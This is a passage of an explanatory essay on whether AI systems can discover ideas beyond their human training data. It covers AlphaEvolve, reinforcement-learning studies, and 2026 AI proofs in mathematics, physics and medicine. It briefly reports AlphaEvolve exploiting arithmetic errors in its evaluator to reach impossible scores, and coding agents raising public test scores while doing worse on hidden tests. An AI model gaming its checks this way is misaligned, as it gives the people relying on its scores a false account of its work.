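One of its problems was the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions nobody knows it, but the best arrangement before AlphaEvolve had 592 spheres, and mathematicians have proved that there can't be more than 868. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain how the system works. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and the evaluator. One cycle then goes like this:

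1. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better-scoring programs it has collected and shows them to the language model.
2. The language model writes a modified program. This program usually isn't a solution but a method of searching for one.
3. The evaluator runs the program for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. The program starts from the best arrangement so far and may try millions of others.
4. The evaluator scores the best arrangement that the program found. For spheres of radius 1, it adds up 2 − d for every pair whose centres are a distance d apart, if d is less than 2. A total of zero means that no spheres overlap.
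5. AlphaEvolve stores the program with its score, and the best programs become material for later cycles.

Google DeepMind tested its AlphaEvolve system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it 20% of the time. In one case, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11-dimensional space, one more than the previous record. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

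By keeping partial successes, the search can reach programs that the language model would almost never write in one attempt. Suppose a better program needs five changes, and the model proposes each of them once in 100 tries. The chance of getting all five at once is one in 10 billion. But if each change raises the score by itself, the system can keep it and look for the next, which takes about 500 tries in total.

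This stops working when the intermediate steps don't raise the score. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it does best when small improvements show up in the score, so the evaluator measures how much the spheres overlap instead of just rejecting every arrangement with an overlap.

People also gave AlphaEvolve more than the problem itself. On a question about sets of whole numbers, it couldn't beat the record until the researchers showed it code for a known construction. On another, it did much better as soon as they told it how good a solution could be, but not how to build one. Setting up a problem took a few hours on average, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding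 constructions already within reach of current mathematics, and is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new insight.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems. The most common edit adjusted a number in the program. Structural edits were more likely to improve the score but were less common. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program, and most of the other attempts didn't lead to a better program. A record score can therefore come from a new idea or from many small adjustments, and the score alone doesn't show which.

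Tuning still helps the feedback loop between AI and AI research. AlphaEvolve sped up one of the main calculations in Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%. By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company was regularly using the system to help design its next AI chips.

### From Go to language models

In this kind of search, the language model's weights stay the same and the discovery is in the program the model wrote. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so the model itself gets better.

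The classic example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017. Given a Go position, its neural network estimated how promising each move was and who would win. Before every move, a search program used these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually found a better move than the network alone would have. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search program's choices and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next searches better, and the cycle repeated.

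AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and no human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind also trained a similar network on expert human games. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day of training.

Language models can't start from nothing in this way. Even random play in Go eventually produces a winner, so a system can learn from its first game, but random words will practically never solve a mathematics problem. A language model therefore starts reinforcement learning with what it learned in pretraining, and the argument about inheritance narrows to the question of how far the rewards can take it from that starting point.

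DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, made the method widely known. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) explains that R1's training used two yes-or-no rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for the right format. Neither reward graded the reasoning in between, so the model could find its own way to the answer, and it began to check and reconsider its work.

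The usual training method compares a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, even though the problems it always fails are the ones where it most needs something new.

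### Whether rewards add new abilities

Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, pass@1 is 1% and pass@256 is about 92%. A model can therefore have a high pass@256 even if it only sometimes finds the answer, but it must be dependable to have a high pass@1.

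Training can raise one and lower the other. Here is an invented case with two problems:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 5% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 3% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but with tens or hundreds, the *base models* (the same models before reinforcement learning) caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

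The base models could reach correct answers through valid reasoning, not only by luck. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 very hard problems, and for 24 of them the base model had produced at least one valid solution. The base model also gave high probabilities to the solutions that the trained model wrote. They concluded that this kind of training made models find good solutions more often but didn't give them new ways to reason, whereas distillation from a stronger model did extend what a model could solve. They left open whether much longer training, or training in which a model acts and sees the results, would lead to a different result.

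Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training taught a model to solve some kinds of problem that its base model failed at, however many attempts the base model was given. They trained the model, which has 1.5 billion weights, for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and science questions. It improved most where the base model had been weakest.

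Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, targeted the problems on which every attempt fails. They used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what each of five models could solve. They then gave each model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, ran reinforcement learning, and repeated the process twice. Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. After the new training, the models could solve 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had never solved, but they could no longer solve 38 that they had solved before.

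The teacher makes this weaker evidence for learning by reward than it seems. Some of the new ability may have come from the worked solutions, as in distillation, and a model at the frontier of human knowledge has no more advanced teacher. Results for ordinary reinforcement learning also varied widely. It raised one model's pass@256 on a competition from 12% to 37%, more than the new method did, but lowered another's from 20% to 10%.

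A simple experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) helps explain why the studies disagree. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds 3 to the first digit, so 48213 becomes 78213. All three models learned to do each operation perfectly, but none could do them in sequence, even with 64 attempts at each of 150 problems.

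Reinforcement learning on sequences then had no effect on two of the models but raised the third's score from 0% to 48%. Qu found that the third model had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began. After Qu gave one of the other models 100 examples of sequences, reinforcement learning raised its score from 6% to 45%. Its pass@64, the share of problems it solves at least once in 64 attempts, also rose from 18% to 48%, so training did more than make it reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

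This fits a group of studies on combining skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning can build new combinations if the model already has the separate skills, and otherwise only amplifies what is there. Qu's results add that having the skills isn't enough if the model never combines them successfully. But models can go beyond the combinations in their training problems. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training a small model on problems made by joining two others raised its accuracy from 40% to 69% on problems made by joining three. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, such as making 36 from 3, 5 and 7. After training, the model could solve puzzles with more numbers than it had practised with, and puzzles whose solutions had a structure it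 hadn't seen.

So reinforcement learning can add abilities, but it builds them from skills the model already has and needs an occasional success to start from. This limits it less than it might seem, because many proofs and programs are long chains of steps, and improving each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the chain. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, it will complete the solution more than a third of the time. The base model would need too many attempts to match that in practice, even though training only "sharpened" each step.

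None of these experiments used a frontier model, and companies now train on far more problems for far longer. Test scores jumped between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss, but that doesn't settle the question either, because most tests score a model's first attempt.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think human data will soon matter much less. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI has used up most of the best human data, or soon will, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems and technologies. They think a system needs a source of data that improves as the system does, and that only its own experience can provide one. Their example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and produced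 another 100 million through reinforcement learning.

Silver and Sutton also object to having people grade an AI's proposals in advance. If an expert marks a plan down because it looks strange, the system can never learn that it works. They want rewards to come from what happens after the system acts, such as changes in a patient's heart rate or exam scores. Like Felin and Holweg, they think a system can correct the mistaken ideas it inherits only by acting on the world and observing the results.

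Learning from experience is a good answer to the claim that models can't get beyond their human data, but it is slow when each trial takes a long time. AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games in three days because a computer can play Go very fast. If each game had taken a day, playing them one after another would have taken more than 13,000 years. Even 10,000 copies that played at once and pooled what they learned would have needed 490 days. A clinical trial or a growing season takes much longer than a day, and running thousands of them side by side is expensive.

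### When there is no good checker

AlphaEvolve and reinforcement learning both depend on a check that takes little enough computation to run thousands or millions of times. The check must also be very reliable, especially when good answers are rare. If one candidate in 10,000 is correct, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, then out of a million candidates it will accept 100 correct answers and about 10,000 wrong ones. Only about 1% of the answers it accepts will be correct. A proof checker that never accepts a false proof would leave just the 100. In reinforcement learning, accepting wrong answers makes the problem worse, because training then rewards the model for them and it produces more.

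A search can also find mistakes in the checker. In one early experiment, AlphaEvolve proposed extremely irregular functions that exploited errors in the evaluator's arithmetic and got impossibly high scores. Pelleriti and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in programming contests, where the systems received scores on public tests but not on the hidden tests that decided the result. Two of the four systems did worse on the hidden tests for at least 30% of the problems, even as their public scores rose.

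Researchers are trying to train models without a way to check their answers. *SARL* (2026) describes the dependence on automatic checks as a "bottleneck of verifiability" and proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning instead of its answer. This needs no answer key, but well-structured reasoning can still be wrong, as Lorentz's careful account of the ether was.

Another approach, from Yuxin Zuo and colleagues' *TTRL* (2025), is to let a model attempt a problem many times and treat its most common answer as correct. This has the same weakness as the earlier majority vote, because all the votes come from one model and reflect its misconceptions, which training then strengthens. The method can make a model more consistent on problems it usually gets right, but it will reinforce a wrong answer when the correct one is rare.

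In medicine and other fields where answers depend partly on judgment, developers can have a second model grade each answer against a written checklist, as Anisha Gunjal and colleagues did in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). This is much cheaper than asking a doctor every time. But if the checklist is based on what experts approve of today, an answer earns no credit for proposing a treatment that they wrongly dismiss. Silver and Sutton raised the same objection to grading in advance.

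## What AI's discoveries in mathematics and science show

A proof checker accepts any correct proof, even one that experts would have thought not worth looking for. So if search and reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what people have written, it should happen first in mathematics, and failure there would be strong evidence against the models' ability to do this.

The results were still modest in 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the AlphaEvolve team tried its system on 67 problems, and the system improved slightly on the best known answer to 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians involved, thought an expert could have got any one of these results in a few months. These were known-method results, the lowest of the three grades in the first section, but the 2026 results are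 harder to grade.

### A conjecture that most experts believed

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square form four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles joined along an edge form five. For large n, Erdős used a square grid. Two grid points are √65 steps apart if one is eight across and one up from the other, or seven across and four up, because 64 + 1 and 49 + 16 both equal 65. A point far from the edge has 16 neighbours at that distance, and the grid can be shrunk so that √65 steps become one unit. In a larger grid, a point can have 32 neighbours at a distance of √1,105 steps. The number of pairs therefore grows faster than the number of points, but only slightly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs eventually falls below n^(1+ε).

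An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. The points of Erdős's grid can be written as a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with richer number systems of higher and higher dimension, then projected the points back onto the plane. Each system contains a great many numbers at a distance of 1 from zero. Adding one of these to a point gives another point one unit away, so each supplies a new direction for pairs of points one unit apart.

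The simplified version by Alon and colleagues gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is so small that the formula doesn't guarantee more pairs than points until the number of points has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. But the conjecture was about what happens as the number of points grows without limit, so any fixed ε above zero refutes it.

Nearly every part of the proof had precedents in earlier human work. The endless sequence of number systems comes from a theorem that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s, and mathematicians had already used such sequences to design codes and pack spheres. One counting step resembles a method of Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The new step was letting the dimension grow without limit in this problem. Thomas Bloom says that to find the proof, a human would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős always believed, think other number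 systems worth exploring, and know the relevant theory well. Few people met all four conditions. Jacob Tsimerman similarly told Scientific American that AI systems can work through difficult mathematics for longer than mathematicians can without getting overwhelmed.

This result is the best evidence against the idea that a model must side with the majority of its sources, as the imaginary model of 1633 did. Almost everyone who had written about the problem expected the conjecture to be true. Timothy Gowers, one of the mathematicians who wrote the commentary, had thought about the problem and never considered trying to disprove it. But this kind of dissent is easier than Galileo's, because proving and disproving a conjecture are both obvious things to try, and a model that tries the unpopular option loses only some computing time.

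Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the field's most prestigious journal, without hesitation. Yet he was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, which he thought would have needed a major new idea. To make this distinction more precise, he suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient set of hints is k bits long, an expert without it can try all 2ᵏ possibilities, so the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof once the hints are known. The number of possibilities grows from 1,024 when k = 10 to about a trillion when k = 40.

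The hints for this proof seem short. They include looking for a counterexample, generalising Erdős's grid and using number systems of increasing dimension. Gowers suspects that Guth and Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, which brought in several surprising ideas, would need many more bits. His measure also accounts for surprise, since a one-bit hint is worth more than one bit to people who are confident of the opposite. He conceded that he was speculating, and he didn't expect AI to stay limited to short hints. In May he predicted that it would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

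### Three inputs with the same output

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Some of these maps are reversible locally, meaning two inputs very close together always give different outputs. The conjecture held that such a map must be reversible everywhere, so no two inputs, however far apart, give the same output.

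In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a map of three variables. He credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, and Claude Fable with work leading to the map (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*). Anyone can check by hand that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse.

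Finding the map, however, is hard. Terence Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that local reversibility requires roughly 1,300 coefficients to cancel. A polynomial of the right size has 120 adjustable coefficients, so the map's three polynomials have only 360 in total. Trying formulas at random would almost certainly fail.

Tao then explains why the cancellation happens. Multiplying a linear expression such as x − 1 by a quadratic such as (x − 2)(x − 3) gives a cubic with roots 1, 2 and 3. Any of those roots could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same cubic. But if the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly, and anyone who knew which root belonged to the linear factor can still pick it out. Multiplication is therefore locally reversible as long as the two factors don't share a root, but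 it isn't globally reversible. The two factors have five coefficients in all, while the counterexample needs three variables. Two extra conditions cut the five dimensions down to three, and with a good choice of conditions the resulting curved space is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao has no fully satisfactory explanation for that last step.

None of this needs a recent theory, so the idea could have been a short but very surprising hint. The geometric explanation also came after the formula, so mathematicians knew the conjecture was false before they knew why. Tao used a chatbot to check some of his calculations while working out the explanation. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg says the result didn't change his view of what AI can do, because a single counterexample is exactly what he would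 expect it to find. His point is fair about the type of result, but it is hard to see how trial and error alone would have reached this one.

### Who had the idea for Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For nearly 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Blowup happens, for example, when a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x². At time t it equals 1/(1 − t), so it reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and infinity at t = 1. In a real fluid, friction works against such growth, which makes the question hard. In 2014, Tao proved that a modified version of the equations can blow up.

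In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the real equations can do so too, if a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, which adds up to a century of work for one agent. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that formalising and verifying the proof took another 17 hours.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster believes OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he was doing with Alpöge, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months couldn't have influenced its model. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge, also with a lot of help from AI, released a stronger result in which no outside force acts on the fluid.

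The answer matters for the inheritance claim. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the approach and the agents did an enormous amount of work. If OpenAI is right, two groups were pursuing related ideas at about the same time, as mathematicians often do when ideas are within reach. On either account, this isn't a clear case of an AI having an idea that nobody else was close to.

In October OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work it rests on, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. Missing citations make a model look more original than it is, because readers credit it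 with ideas it took from the literature. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, an independent panel of mathematicians has urged AI companies to publish the model, the prompts and the computing power behind each result. The prompts would be especially useful because they would show what people had told the model.

### The Riemann hypothesis

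Number theorists have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers there are up to x. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far wrong the formula can be. Bernhard Riemann expressed it through the zeta function, which equals zero at infinitely many points in a vertical strip between 0 and 1. If none of these zeros lies to the right of the vertical line at θ, the error is at most about x^θ, apart from minor factors. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes up to 10¹⁰⁰. With θ = 0.9 the error could be about 10⁹⁰, and with θ = ½, which is Riemann's claim, it is at most about 10⁵⁰.

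Nobody had proved this for any θ below 1 until October 2026, when OpenAI's model did. The result is known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating calls it a "colossal shock" and says the proof uses many things people had toyed with but perhaps hadn't had the courage or foresight to put together.

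Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis six weeks later. Alpöge's published account, much of which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows who contributed what. The proof started from an argument in OpenAI's October work, which Alpöge connected with a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used around 1969 to prove a version of the hypothesis for another number system.

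Stepanov's method counts points by making them zeros of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros. If every point to be counted is a tenfold zero, which uses up ten of the 100, there can be at most ten points, so a higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity, which is one reason mathematicians had never extended the method to the original hypothesis. By Alpöge's account, ideas from a simpler case led him and Claude to try imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which are ways of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude then suggested using about √X lifts for a sum over whole numbers up to X, or a million lifts when X is a trillion. Alpöge thought this one suggestion would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

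The other ingredients are mostly large theories from the twentieth century. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists Galois representations and Iwasawa-type bounds among the tools for the hardest estimate, after which fairly standard analysis finishes the proof. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. A whole number divisible by 1,000 but smaller than 1,000 must be zero, and number theorists have long used more elaborate forms of that trick.

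Judging how new the combination is will take longer. Keating's first impression was that this proof used "completely different ingredients" from the October proof. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to say how much of it was deep theory-building and how much was existing technique. Alpöge released 17 million lines of computer-checkable code instead of a readable paper, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said mathematicians knew the proof was correct without knowing what it was.

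They have made some progress since. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the code to about 76,000 lines within five days, so most of the original length did not reflect depth. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft guide that reduces the argument to thirteen statements in classical language but relies on the computer-checked version to prove them.

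Before the proof, Tao was among those who thought AI was far from proving the hypothesis. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, he said in March 2026 that it would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. In October he guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. That date was more than two decades too late, but the proof may well have come from the kind of connection he described.

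The neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure this in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. He sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. Three of the proofs were by humans, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, sorted the files automatically by name, and Alpöge has said that the original code contains a lot of unnecessary material, which could inflate such a count.

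Zador compares Claude's approach with that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further ahead than any human could. The comparison is right about breadth, because no person knows all those fields, but it understates the role of judgment. A proof with 100 steps and ten plausible choices at each step has 10¹⁰⁰ possible routes, and no computer can try more than a tiny fraction of them. Whatever found the √X chain must have been good at guessing which routes were worth trying, an ability Felin and Holweg had thought only people had.

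### Grading the results

The grades below follow the specialists' comments. In each case somebody could reasonably argue for a different one.

| Result | Grade | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | New method, near the border with known method | Almost all the parts were in the literature |
| Jacobian counterexample | New method, as a new construction | One formula, which people explained afterwards |
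| Navier–Stokes blowup with a force | Unsettled | Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about where the method came from |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Known method, in a new combination | The combination had escaped every expert |
| Riemann hypothesis | New method | Specialists are still working out what the proof does, and Alpöge guided it |

Together these results refute the strong form of the inheritance claim, that a model trained on human text can't produce an important idea that isn't in the text. They fit a weaker form quite well, since people had posed all the problems, and the methods that are understood combine existing theories in ways nobody had managed.

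Famous successes also make the models seem to succeed more often than they do. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI's October release came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 families of results settled one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. That is still remarkable, given an average of three hours of computing per result. But Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes that only about 42% of the main results had a computer-checkable version at the time. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

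### Physics, biology and medicine

Results in theoretical physics look similar to those in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in *TheoPhysEval*, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3. Graders first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. Wolf had complained that the hardest AI tests only contain questions with known answers, but in these cases the accepted answer was wrong and the model didn't reproduce it. However, the questions were well defined, and people had chosen them.

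*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes Denario, a system that works more like a research group. Its several AI agents search the literature, write and run code, and test hypotheses. When researchers asked it to find the hidden symmetries that keep certain modified theories of gravity free of unphysical behaviour, it identified them on its own.

Biology needs experiments, so AI's part usually ends with a proposal. In Google's AI co-scientist, described in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, some agents generate hypotheses and others criticise them. Another language model then ranks the hypotheses by comparing them in pairs, but the real test comes later in a laboratory. In the system's best-known test, José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it why the same pieces of DNA turn up in very different bacteria. Within two days, it produced a top-ranked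 answer that the pieces of DNA attach themselves to the tails of different viruses. Penadés's team had reached the same conclusion after about a decade of work but hadn't yet published it.

That test is weaker evidence of originality than it appears. Penadés later said that all the pieces had already been published separately, including in a paper by his own team, and that the system had put them together. The comparison between two days and ten years is also misleading, because much of the decade went into experiments that showed the answer was true, and the system did no experiments.

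A second test compared AI and human choices directly. Gary Peltz at Stanford tested treatments for liver scarring on lab-grown human liver tissue, using three types of drug the co-scientist had proposed and two he had picked himself. Two of the AI's three had an effect, and neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are far too few to show that the AI chooses drugs better, but the result is a reason to repeat the comparison on a larger scale.

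Clinical evidence is scarcer still. One of the most advanced examples is rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Insilico Medicine's AI systems picked the protein it blocks and designed the molecule. Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported a trial with 71 patients in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. After 12 weeks, the volume of air that patients could breathe out had risen by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fallen by 20 in the placebo group. Each of these groups had only about 18 patients, and their uncertainty ranges overlap, at 11 to 186 for the drug and −116 to 76 for the placebo. Even a clearly positive result would have called for a larger and longer trial.

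Mathematical proofs can be checked far faster than medical ideas. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that independent groups certified all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof in about a day. The slower record in medicine may therefore be due more to how long experiments take than to the quality of the ideas. Slow experiments also give a model far fewer results to learn from.

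### New questions and new concepts

Others have already used methods that AI found. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the technique behind the unit distance result within a week and used it to disprove another major conjecture. Alpöge built on an argument from OpenAI's model. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the Riemann method to a wider family of zeta functions, as Root.cz reports.

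No comparably clear case has emerged of a field taking up a question that an AI posed or a concept that it introduced. Mathematicians call posing such questions and introducing such concepts theory-building. Hindustan Times gives the example of negative numbers, without which nobody could subtract three from two. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, says that mathematics isn't solved and that his company's model isn't building new branches of it. The Riemann proof could still contain a concept worth naming, but somebody will have to extract it first.

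Jimenez and colleagues expect people to keep this role. They borrow the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term "adjacent possible" for everything latent in existing knowledge. They think AI is superb at exploring it, while the best human scientists create new possibilities by reframing a problem or noticing that nobody has asked the important question.

The problem with this argument is that people tend to decide after the fact what was latent. Every theorem is latent in the axioms it follows from, so any proof, however original, could count as adjacent. In June 2026, Jimenez and colleagues also wrote that AI systems used in isolation interpolate but do not extrapolate. A month later, it would be hard to describe the Jacobian counterexample as interpolation. A better test would be to name some open frameworks in advance and see who builds them.

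The lack of AI-made concepts is also weaker evidence than a failed attempt to produce them would be. OpenAI gave its model thousands of existing problems to solve, but nobody has reported an effort of similar size to have a model invent worthwhile problems, and Wolf's complaint was that companies reward the wrong thing. Most of the results are only weeks or months old, and a field usually needs years to adopt a new concept.

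### Checkable and open-ended work

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan generalise from this pattern in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. On that view, solved conjectures are a poor guide to what AI will do in management, law or policy, where no program can score thousands of attempts.

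METR found that the models it tested did worse on work that a program can't check. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

However, the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks can grow while models improve quickly at both. If success on checkable tasks rises from 20% to 90% while success on open-ended tasks rises from 10% to 40%, the gap grows from 10 points to 50, but the models become four times as likely to succeed at open-ended work. In 2026, OpenAI's agents improved quickly on its researchers' longer tasks, which are much messier than benchmark tasks.

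The best reply is that AI may not need to close the gap to speed up its own development. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including making better AI. Much AI research can be tested this way, by measuring a training run's loss, a program's running time, or a new model's benchmark scores. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from scaling something up and fixing what breaks, much of that work can be checked.

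The reply is strongest for work done after somebody has chosen a goal. *TheoPhysEval* contains research questions in physics, but physicists had first turned them into calculations with a single right answer, and to do that they needed a sense of which calculations were worth doing.

In principle, a company could also train that skill by rewarding a model for asking questions that turn out to be fruitful. But the company could not give the reward until other researchers had worked on the questions. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians learned how much depended on it by building on it for more than a century.

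## Whether intelligence is a collective achievement that builds up slowly

Mathematicians took generations to learn how important Riemann's question was, and some anthropologists think most human intelligence also builds up over generations. They think people are clever mainly because they inherit what a great many others worked out, and that one brain adds very little in a lifetime. If they are right, a single artificial mind might not get far ahead on its own either, however fast it thinks.

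### The collective brain

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, use the term *collective brain* for a population of connected people who together produce and keep innovations that none of them could have come up with alone. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, and Michael Muthukrishna, a behavioural scientist at the London School of Economics, point out that more than one person independently came up with calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection. This is easier to explain if the ideas behind them were already circulating and someone only had to combine them than if inventions came from rare geniuses.

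In Henrich and Muthukrishna's theory, innovation depends on how many people there are, how well connected they are, how faithfully they pass on what they know, and how differently they think. Larger populations generally innovate more, because they have more ideas and are less likely to lose a rare skill by accident. But a population can be too connected. If everyone hears at once about the first solution that works, they all improve that one, and the early version of a better idea can't compete. They give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of the cars built in the United States in 1900. Ford's Model T beat them on price and range in 1908, and electric cars largely vanished from American roads for a century.

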